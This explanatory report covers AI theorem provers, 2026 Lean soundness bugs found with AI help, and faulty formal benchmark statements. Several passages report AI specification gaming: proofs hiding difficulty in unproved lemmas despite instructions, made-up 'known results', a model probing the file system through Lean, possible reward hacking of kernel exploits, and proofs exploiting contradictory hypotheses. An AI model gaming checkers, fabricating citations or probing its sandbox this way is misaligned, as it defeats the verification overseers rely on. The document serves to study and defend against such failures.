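Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford this kind of training and that taking several days to solve a problem is slow. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of familiar concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

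### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tried an earlier version of AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO, freezing the system before the organizers released the problems. Experts then wrote formal statements of the five non-geometry problems. Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, was so awkward to formalize that their attempts on the first day failed. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6, but AlphaProof worked from the experts' versions. The judges had told the team that they were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems.

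Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with some property. Gemini generated 500 possible answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each answer. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

AlphaProof solved all three of these problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. Each took two to three days of extra training. One of them was Problem 6, the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal statement. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

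The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 out of 42 points. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the gold-medal threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, so the score does not measure how the systems would have done under competition rules.

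### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, relies mostly on a general language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes a basic version in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file containing the theorem and a `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean tries to compile the file after each round of edits, and Gemini uses any error messages to decide what to change. If the proof is still incomplete at the end of a session, Gemini writes notes for the next session. Markers in the file show which parts Gemini may edit, and a separate program checks that it hasn't made unsafe changes to the theorem.

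The full version adds AlphaProof, which Gemini can call to prove individual steps, and a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Because Lean doesn't give partial scores, a cheaper Gemini model compares the unfinished proofs and ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty.

The team tried this version on 353 formal statements of problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the runs on the other 344 statements. Two of the nine had been open since 1970. The nine come from seven numbered problems in an online catalog, because two of those problems have two parts. Two of the nine are variants of the main problem, and one of these variants did not come from Erdős himself.

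Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). According to *OEIS Open* (2026), Gemini selected 500 promising conjectures from 2,649 and translated them into Lean, and Tsoukalas and colleagues excluded eight for technical reasons. Before attempting a conjecture, Nexus had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. This check would catch a definition that started at the wrong number, but not a mistake in the conjecture itself, so people also reviewed the statements that Nexus proved. *OEIS Open* describes the risk of a wrong translation as fairly low because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

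Some statements were ambiguous or wrong. Erdős Problem 125 asks about the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive density, which roughly means that they make up a lasting share of all whole numbers. The original wording did not specify the type of density. Natural density is the value that the share settles on as the range of numbers grows, and it does not exist if the share never settles. Lower density is the lowest level that the share keeps approaching, and it always exists. Nexus first found a proof about natural density. After the wording changed to lower density, it proved that the lower density is zero. Something similar happened with part of Problem 741, which now refers to upper density.

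In another case, Nexus solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but only for functions whose values are real numbers. The proof was valid, but only Green could say which problem he had meant, and he told the team that he had intended complex numbers. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended claim, and Nexus proved that it worked.

The failed attempts show the difference between a partial score and a sound checker. In a sample of them, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the highest-ranked proofs often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, a barely reworded version of the theorem. The model did this even when told not to. Other highly ranked attempts relied on "known results" that the model had made up. Lean would not accept any of these attempts as finished because each still contained a `sorry`. STOKE's search similarly found wrong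 programs that scored well on its cost function but that a later check could discard.

The team later ran the basic version on the nine solved problems, and it solved all of them too. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two hard problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others that the team compared. AlphaProof's tree search, on its own, solved none. These results suggest that a good general model with access to Lean now matters more than a specialized prover, although the comparison used only problems that the full version had already solved, and AlphaProof ran without its extra training. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the basic version's success to both better language models and Lean's feedback.

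### What provers can do in 2026

AlphaProof chooses one tactic at a time, but many newer provers write a whole proof, often alongside an explanation in ordinary language. In 2025, two of these, Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 1.6% and 5.3% of the PutnamBench test problems in the comparison by Hubert and colleagues. By April 2026, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent had each solved all 12. The improvement is obvious, although these figures do not measure the rate of progress exactly because the problems and computing budgets differ.

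Open problems are still much harder. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares a newer prover, h1, with Nexus on six of the Erdős statements that Nexus had solved. h1 solved five, but every attempt on Problem 125 ran into Lean's time limit. The h1 team also noticed the model trying to explore the computer's file system through Lean, so they told it that the environment was isolated to keep it from wasting effort.

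Lean also lets researchers test models on unsolved problems, because it can check a proof without a known solution to compare it with. Epoch AI, a research organization, built such a test from 68 open Erdős conjectures. Fifty of the formal statements came from a library maintained by Google DeepMind, and AI translated the other 18. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalog of Erdős problems, reviewed the translations, but Epoch warns that errors may remain. *OEIS Open* points out that a conjecture could also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

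Models can now also translate very long human proofs into Lean. Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines to formalize prizewinning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It started from a detailed human-written plan for 8 dimensions, but worked from the original paper for 24. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines. Aristotle, a commercial Lean prover, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had already produced a Lean proof of one of the seven theorems using Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), which followed in September, addresses part of a major result about quantum computing.

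A person who wants to rely on one of these formalizations only has to read the statement of the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. Lean checks the proofs, including every intermediate lemma, but a mistake in the statement or definitions could leave a valid proof of the wrong result.

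## How far the Lean proof checker can be trusted

A proof that Lean accepts can be trusted only if Lean's logic is consistent and the program that applies it has no bugs that let an invalid proof through. There is strong evidence that the logic is consistent, but in 2026 people using AI models repeatedly found bugs in the program.

### A consistent logic and a correct program

A logic is consistent if its rules cannot produce a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so one proof of it would make the logic useless. Lean would then accept a proof of any statement and also a proof of its negation.

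*Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) presents Mario Carneiro's 2019 proof that Lean's logic is consistent if a slightly extended version of standard set theory is consistent. The proof matches each Lean type with a set and treats a proof of a statement as a member of that statement's set. The set for False is empty, so False has no proof.

The set theory in question is

ZFC + {there are n inaccessible cardinals | n < ω}

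ZFC is the usual foundation of mathematics. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The formula adds the assumption that, for every finite n, there are at least n of them. Lean needs them because it arranges its types in a hierarchy of universes, each containing the ones below, and each universe needs a big enough set to represent it. Carneiro considers this assumption fairly weak by the standards of the field. No weaker assumption would be enough, because Lean can build models of ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Some assumption is unavoidable, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

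Carneiro's proof was about Lean 3. Lean 4, officially released in 2023, is an almost complete rewrite. Its developers kept the proof kernel in C++ but added features to make it faster, including arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types, and built-in projections, which extract one part of a structured value. In a 2024 paper, Carneiro wrote that nested inductive types and a new rule about structures had changed the theory so much that his earlier proof no longer directly applied, although other work covered some of the changes. By then, several soundness bugs had been reported in Lean 4's kernel, while none had ever been reported in Lean 3's.

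Even a perfect consistency proof covers only the rules, and the proof kernel could still skip one of them. The kernel also can't follow the rules completely, because whether two Lean expressions are equal by definition is undecidable. It uses a test that sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions. That is safe in itself, but the test also isn't transitive, which turned out to matter in 2026. It can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C.

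### What else has to work

The proof kernel is the center of Lean's trusted base, but it relies on other software, including the runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs. If the runtime releases memory that is still in use, other data may overwrite part of a proof while the kernel is checking it.

For large whole numbers, Lean's proof kernel calls an arithmetic library, GMP. If GMP returned 14 for 3 × 5, Lean could prove 3 × 5 = 14 by calculation and 3 × 5 = 15 by reasoning, which gives the contradiction 14 = 15. According to its release notes (2026), Lean 4.33.1 requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because earlier versions of GMP had bugs that could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. The portable Linux releases had been using GMP 6.1.2. The update also limits each number in the kernel to 128 MB, or more than 300 million digits, partly to keep calculations within the range where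 GMP has been used heavily.

The compiler matters only if a proof uses `native_decide`. This tactic settles a question by compiling a program, running it and accepting the answer. It is much faster than doing the calculation in the proof kernel, but it relies on the compiled program behaving exactly as defined in Lean's logic.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that led Lean to accept an invalid one-page proof of the theorem. Lean has a function that extracts part of a piece of text. By its logical definition, the function should return nothing when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and the one-page proof relied on this contradiction. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug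 while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. Lean's developers fixed a memory error within about three hours and the mismatch between the definition and the compiled version within five days.

The proof kernel was not at fault here. `native_decide` adds its answer to the proof as an extra axiom, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed that axiom. AlphaProof's final check, which allows only the three usual axioms, would have rejected the proof.

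The outermost part of the trusted base is the harness, the software that runs Lean and records whether it accepted the proof. Recording this reliably is difficult because a Lean file is also a program. Users can invent notation and write their own tactics, so a file can run arbitrary code while Lean is processing it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two formal-methods specialists who give their names as Max and Thomas, lists some of the consequences. A file can change what the word "theorem" does, replace the part of Lean that reads commands, or write to the disk and alter the Lean installation itself. If a harness just opens an untrusted file and looks for error messages, its result depends on the file's author not having done any of these things.

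### From a frontend bug to proofs of False

In an early case, at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied on a bug in Lean's frontend, which turns the text of a Lean file into proof terms for the kernel to check. Frontend bugs can be simple. For example, if Lean fails to warn that a proof still contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, a harness that looks only for warnings will count the theorem as proved.

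Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's chat in December that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks, but that this could become more common. It soon did, at first because people asked for it. In March 2026, a researcher directed Claude Opus 4.6 in a search for soundness bugs. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official proof kernel. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to hit one of the Rocq bugs, so they don't mean that existing Rocq proofs, such as the one behind CryptOpt's checker, are wrong. A more capable model might still find bugs in Lean's kernel that this search missed.

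On July 22, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's proof kernel already rejected free variables (undefined placeholders) in definitions and theorems, but it did not check for them in "opaque" declarations, whose contents are hidden from later proofs. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

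### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent proof kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

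The bug was in how Lean handled inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their values. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. A type is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the proof kernel creates a special version of the list type for trees. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its contents used, this version omitted the parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False.

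Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in a postmortem (excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*) that the failure involved two unrelated bugs. nanoda checked the expression that Lean missed but not the type name attached to a projection, and the old version of nanoda would accept the expression in Kumar's proof. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on July 28, and the Lean team produced a fix an hour after his report.

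Whether this was specification gaming depends on what Kumar asked the model to do. It was a striking case if he asked it to settle the conjecture and it exploited a bug in the checker instead, but not if he asked it to find a bug. The evidence points toward a deliberate demonstration. In a comment on the post by Max and Thomas, Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in launching his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped write and that comes with a formal proof of its own soundness, so he had a commercial reason to show that Lean could fail.

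That comment does not show what the prompt was or how much of the exploit came from the model. According to the postmortem, Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had become known just before, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. The case is good evidence that a model can help build a proof that fools two checkers, but not that a model did so against its user's wishes.

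The Lean team then reviewed related code. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, from August 10, list five fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs could affect even people who used the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs: the Collatz bug and one in the code that recognizes when a type is a proposition.

### Three more routes to False

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The fixes first appeared in version 4.33.1 on August 21 and were included in 4.34.0 on September 14. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 attribute the discoveries to adversarial testing with AI and state that all three need a deliberately constructed input, so ordinary source code would not trigger them.

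The first involved the equality test that can confirm A = B and B = C but not A = C. To save time, the proof kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had grouped A with B and B with C, it accepted A = C, even though it would have rejected A = C if it had checked that first. The new result was correct under Lean's rules, but the change meant that one part of the kernel could rely on the rejection and another part on the acceptance.

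The exploit used this to corrupt a recursor, the rule the proof kernel creates for each inductive type so that people can define functions on it and prove things by induction. A recursor has a type, which describes the result it should produce, and computation rules, which produce that result. In the corrupted recursor, the type and the computation rules did not match, which was enough to derive False. The proof kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared, so the result of a comparison no longer depends on earlier comparisons.

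In the second case, the missing check was whether a value is a proof. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. Suppose the statement is that some prime number is less than 10. One proof might use 3 and another 5. If a program could extract the number from a proof, 3 would equal 5, because the two proofs are equal. Lean therefore forbids taking data out of a proof. To enforce this, the proof kernel simplified an expression's type and checked whether the result marked it as a proposition. If the simplification got stuck partway, the kernel treated the expression as not being a proposition and allowed the extraction. It now rejects the expression instead. An old copy of the faulty test remained in the code for inductive types, which the developers also had to correct.

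The third was in the runtime, which counts how many places in a program refer to each object and releases the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it could hold only about 4.3 billion values before wrapping around. An attacker with at least 18 GB of free memory could force it to wrap, which made the runtime release an object that was still in use, and could then use the resulting corruption to prove False. The counter now freezes when it overflows, so the runtime never releases that object.

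The models found these bugs in deliberate searches, according to the release notes. Max wonders whether some of OpenAI's discoveries began as reward hacking, with a model in training happening on an exploit and being rewarded because Lean accepted the proof. Nothing in the release notes suggests this, but the possibility matters to companies that train models on Lean proofs, since rewarding a rare exploit can teach a model to use it often.

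### Comparator and independent proof kernels

Lean's developers recommend a tool, comparator, for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The person who wants the proof supplies a challenge file containing the formal statement. Comparator processes the untrusted solution inside a sandbox, which limits what the solution's code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the finished definitions and proofs as plain data, compares the theorem with the one in the challenge file, and has the proof checked outside the sandbox. Redefining "theorem" in the solution doesn't help a false proof pass, because none of the solution's code runs in the process that accepts or rejects the proof.

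Comparator cannot help if the exported proof itself exploits a bug in the proof kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2, the Collatz disproof survived the export. The remedy is to run the exported proof through other proof kernels as well. Lean's June 2026 overview lists nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn, along with a public arena where anyone can submit another. lean4lean is Carneiro's proof kernel, written in Lean. Broekhoff's slides reproduce Carneiro's finding that it can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

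The bugs of 2026 are a reasonable test of how much these extra checkers add:

| Bug in the official proof kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in a nested type (Collatz) | Did not have this bug, but an old version accepted the proof because of another | Had the same bug |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both exploits | No result in the release notes |
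| Taking data out of a proof | Accepted the bogus proof | Probably did not have the bug |
| Overflowing reference counter | Not affected | Uses the same runtime, so probably affected |

For each of these, at least one up-to-date alternative checker would have caught the error. But no single alternative caught all of them, and nanoda accepted bogus proofs twice. The second time, it had the same bug as the official kernel, so updating it would not have helped until somebody discovered the problem.

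Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the proof kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is right for mistakes that programmers make independently. If two kernels each wrongly accept one bad proof in a million and their errors are unrelated, both accept only one bad proof in a trillion. But the errors of real kernels are not entirely unrelated. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Lean 4 also has no complete written description of its logic, so anyone who writes a new kernel has to look at what the existing one accepts.

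The multiplication also fails when a search targets both checkers. Suppose a model takes ten days to find a bug in one proof kernel and ten days to find a different bug in another. Fooling both takes about twenty days, plus the work of combining the two exploits in one proof, as Kumar's disproof did. Each extra checker adds to the attacker's work but doesn't multiply it. An extra checker is still worth having, especially since its kernel may have been designed differently, but whether independent checkers suffice depends on how much effort goes into getting past them.

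Lean's developers have therefore also added checks inside the official proof kernel. The kernel used to create recursors and install them without rechecking them. It now checks that each recursor has a valid type and that each computation rule produces a result of the expected type. Checking only that the result has some type would miss a rule that omits an input, because the result would still be a valid function of that input, though not the expected value. The new checks can catch the effects of a bug that nobody has found yet. A separate tool by Joachim Breitner, lean-inductive-models, translates inductive types into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both exploits of the equality bug.

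### De Moura, Paulson and the size of the proof kernel

De Moura's postmortem presents the Collatz failure as a bug in one program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He concludes that independent checking still works, since the false disproof needed different bugs in two programs, but that people who depend on it must keep both programs current. The frontend also rejects the invalid expression if it is written in the ordinary way, so Kumar's proof had to send its definition directly to the proof kernel. De Moura essentially argues that Lean stores every proof in a form that other programs can check, and that each disagreement between them exposes a bug to fix.

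In his Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, criticizes designs that put so much into the proof kernel. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

Lean's proof kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, so a mistake in those rules can make a false theorem provable. Isabelle and its relative HOL Light instead construct lists, trees and recursive functions from a few basic principles, using code outside the kernel, and prove that they behave as they should. If that code has a bug, the construction fails, but no false theorem becomes provable. This keeps HOL Light's kernel to about 500 lines, which one person can read carefully. Formally proving the kernel correct is also much more realistic at that size,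 and this has been done for Candle, a version of HOL Light.

In return, Lean's design lets its proof kernel evaluate functions directly, which makes proofs with a lot of calculation practical. Lean also keeps the whole proof as a term, which nanoda and comparator need in order to check it. HOL Light normally keeps the theorem and discards the proof, so a second checker has nothing to check unless someone has recorded the steps.

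The bugs of 2026 mostly support Paulson. They involved large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections, which Lean 4's developers added to the proof kernel for speed. Old versions of GMP could get arithmetic wrong, the Collatz disproof exploited nested types, and the rule against taking data out of proofs failed for projections. A smaller kernel would not have prevented every problem, though. It would still run on a runtime that could corrupt its memory, and a compiler bug could still affect anyone who used a shortcut like `native_decide`.

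A formal proof of the checker's correctness could combine the two approaches. In the long term, Carneiro plans to prove in Lean that lean4lean follows Lean's rules. In his 2024 paper he argued that testing is a poor way to find soundness bugs, because they are rare and usually occur in cases the programmer never thought of. A proof has to cover those cases. But Max and Thomas's post lists nested inductive types among the last parts of the theory missing from lean4lean's formalization, so the proof does not yet cover the feature that allowed the Collatz disproof to be accepted.

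### Whether people would notice

Max wins a $256 bet with Thomas if, within a year of their post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it but take 48 hours or more to find that it is flawed. Both flaws in the formal statement and bugs in Lean count.

Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating. Max argues that companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on Lean proofs, that this training keeps producing models that cheat, and that attacks can come from unexpected places. Rowhammer, a known attack, changes data in a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip.

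Thomas, who works on Lean tools for the Mathlib Initiative, thinks exploits are fragile because one that gets past the proof kernel must also look normal to a suspicious programmer who examines it in other ways. The Collatz disproof did not look normal, since its definition fails as ordinary source code. People can also inspect proofs without running untrusted code, because comparator exports them as plain data. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit in a very large proof, since models can now write far more code than anyone can read.

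On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with a great deal of help from Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (2026) reports that a day later the Mathlib Initiative and the nonprofit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* adds that the two organizations had confirmed that the code stated the right hypothesis and compiled, and had run independent proof checkers on it.

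These are the right checks, and they are much stronger than a single successful run of Lean. The proof could still be invalid only if it exploited bugs that survived the summer's fixes and affected every checker used, or if the reviewers missed a mistake in the formal statement. The bugs OpenAI reported needed deliberately constructed inputs, so a proof is very unlikely to trigger one like them by accident. Jennifer Nielsen, a physics student, claimed to have found a fatal flaw on the day of the announcement, but Singal reports that the experts stood by the result.

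However, no person has followed the whole argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge described the code as "full of garbage" and suggested that much of it might be unnecessary. Mathematicians could check a shorter version without relying on Lean.

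## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

When Lean's proof kernel accepts a proof, it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement matches the intended problem. A mistake in the statement is therefore part of the specification gap, and fixing every bug in Lean would not remove it.

### Arithmetic that differs from a textbook's

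Lean requires a function to return a value for every input of the right type. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The claim (n − 1) + 1 = n is therefore false when n is 0, because the left side is 0 + 1 = 1. Adding the condition n > 0 makes the claim true, and so does declaring n an integer, since the integers include −1.

Other operations have similar conventions:

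- Dividing a number by zero gives 0.
- The square root of a negative real number is 0, and so is the logarithm of zero.
- Dividing one natural number by another drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0.

Lean can assign a value to 2/0 without making its logic inconsistent, because ordinary mathematics leaves 2/0 undefined, provided that theorems about division require a nonzero divisor where they need one. But someone translating a problem into Lean can change its meaning without seeing an error message.

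*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects examples from benchmarks, the problem sets researchers use to compare provers. One problem concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, ...} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, ...}, so N contains all of M plus the number 1. The Lean version used natural numbers, which can't be negative, so b² − 4b comes out as 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3. This turns N into {5, 10, 17, ...}, and the theorem is false because N no longer contains 2, which is in M.

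The same kind of slip can make a very hard problem trivial. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, still open in August 2026, is that for every whole number n > 2 there are positive whole numbers x < y < z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. Suppose a translator used natural-number division. For n of 5 or more, 4/n would be 0, so 2, 3 and 4 would work, because 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For n = 3 or 4, 4/n would be 1, so 1, 2 and 3 would work, because 1 = 1 + 0 + 0. Lean would accept this proof, although it doesn't prove the conjecture. Using rational numbers restores the intended meaning.

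### Hypotheses that contradict each other

An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, included an Olympiad problem about an endless repeating word made of the letters a and b. The word has period N if shifting it by N places leaves it unchanged. In the problem, N is the smallest period and is greater than 2^n, and the task is to prove that at least n shorter words have a certain property.

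The Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no N′ less than N be a period. But N′ could be 0, and shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so 0 is always a period. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and since any statement follows from a contradiction, the theorem was true whatever its conclusion.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that does this in about ten lines. It derives the contradiction without using the property that the problem is about. Lean correctly accepted it. The correct condition applies only to values of N′ greater than 0, and CombiBench's maintainers have since fixed the error.

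### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), with 10,318 problems in total. Some of their programs search each statement for risky patterns. If a statement subtracts b from a in the natural numbers, for example, the program tries to prove that b ≤ a and issues a warning only if it fails. Other programs test small values for counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

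The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical confirmation of a defect (one sentence in the paper gives 399). Dividing the findings by the 10,318 problems would not give an error rate, because one statement can produce several warnings, and the versions overlap, so the same mistake may count more than once. Some warnings are also false alarms, because a program may miss a condition hidden inside a definition. The team labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found 13 false alarms. The programs also cannot detect a statement that avoids all the arithmetic traps but is about the wrong thing.

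About half of the 398 confirmed defects appear to be axioms declared in ProverBench's files. An axiom lets a prover cite a fact without proving it, which is a serious flaw in a test, but it does not show that anyone mistranslated the problem. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 confirmed defects among 5,560 problems, so at most about 2.5% of its statements have a defect that the programs could confirm. An unknown number have other defects.

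The audit divides faults into three groups according to where they arise. Evaluation loopholes allow a proof to pass without proper checking, like the frontend bug behind the DeepSeek proofs. Maintenance faults include outdated definitions, unrecorded changes and errors in the original problem. For instance, miniF2F has at least five widely used versions, and papers often don't specify which one they tested. Fidelity faults arise when somebody translates a problem into Lean:

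| Fidelity fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | A theorem about the midpoints between 997 points does not require the points to be different, so it fails if they all coincide. |
| Missing part of the question | A problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version asks only for the inequality. |
| Missing condition in the conclusion | A problem asks for a prime p with a certain property. The Lean version accepts any p, and p = 1 works trivially. |
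| Work already done for the solver | A problem defines a new operation and asks for a proof that applying it to 2 and 6 gives 100. The Lean version asks for a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. |

Omitting a hypothesis makes a theorem cover more cases, so it becomes harder to prove or, as with the 997 points, false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions usually make a problem easier, but that is right only for omissions from the conclusion.

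One of the audit's main examples is itself doubtful. A linear algebra exercise concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace of V in which T sends only the zero vector to zero, and which T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and the audit claims that the theorem needs it. But the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees such a subspace in any dimension. The Lean version is therefore a true and more general theorem, so even specialists looking for translation errors can misjudge one.

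Correcting faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. In one test, 20 problems with confirmed defects, all unprovable as written, were corrected by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, up from none for both. Corrections to ProofNet strengthened statements that had been too weak, and the provers' scores fell. Because the two effects can partly cancel within a benchmark, a plausible overall score is no evidence that its statements are right. The test of 20 problems shows that corrections can raise scores, but it is too small and selective to show how much published scores would change.

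### Open problems that turned out easier than intended

In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean community whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was correct.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalog of Erdős problems, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier one, with a proof short enough for a mathematics competition. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and miswritten it, but he called this pure speculation.

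People disagree about where the fault lay. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization that Aristotle exploited. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed the Lean statement was faithful to the catalog. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so that the problem followed from a known result. On Tao's and Bloom's accounts, any mistake was in Erdős's wording, not in the translation. Neither account suggests that Aristotle was looking for a loophole.

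A much larger set of cases comes from an experiment that did not use Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 open Erdős problems to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Aletheia's own screening left 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 wrong and 63 correct. But only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 correctly answered a different reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

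Most of these misreadings happened because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used in the catalog. Some technical terms have several accepted meanings, and Aletheia used the wrong one. Other problems contained copying errors or omissions. In Problem 75, the catalog had copied Erdős's wording accurately and Aletheia had solved a nontrivial problem, but outside experts pointed out that the wording itself was flawed.

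Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with such difficulties. But it would help a little with the ambiguous terms, because someone would have to choose a definition before the search began and other people could inspect it, though they could still miss a wrong one.

A prover can return many solutions to faulty statements even if it doesn't look for faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy. If a prover solves half of the faulty statements and 1% of the other 950, it will solve 25 faulty ones and about 10 correct ones. More than 70% of its solutions will then be to the wrong problem, although only 5% of the statements were faulty. This share may be lower for a better prover. If it solved 10% of the correct statements and still half of the faulty ones, the share would fall to about 21%. Training could raise the share if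 it rewarded provers for spotting contradictory hypotheses.

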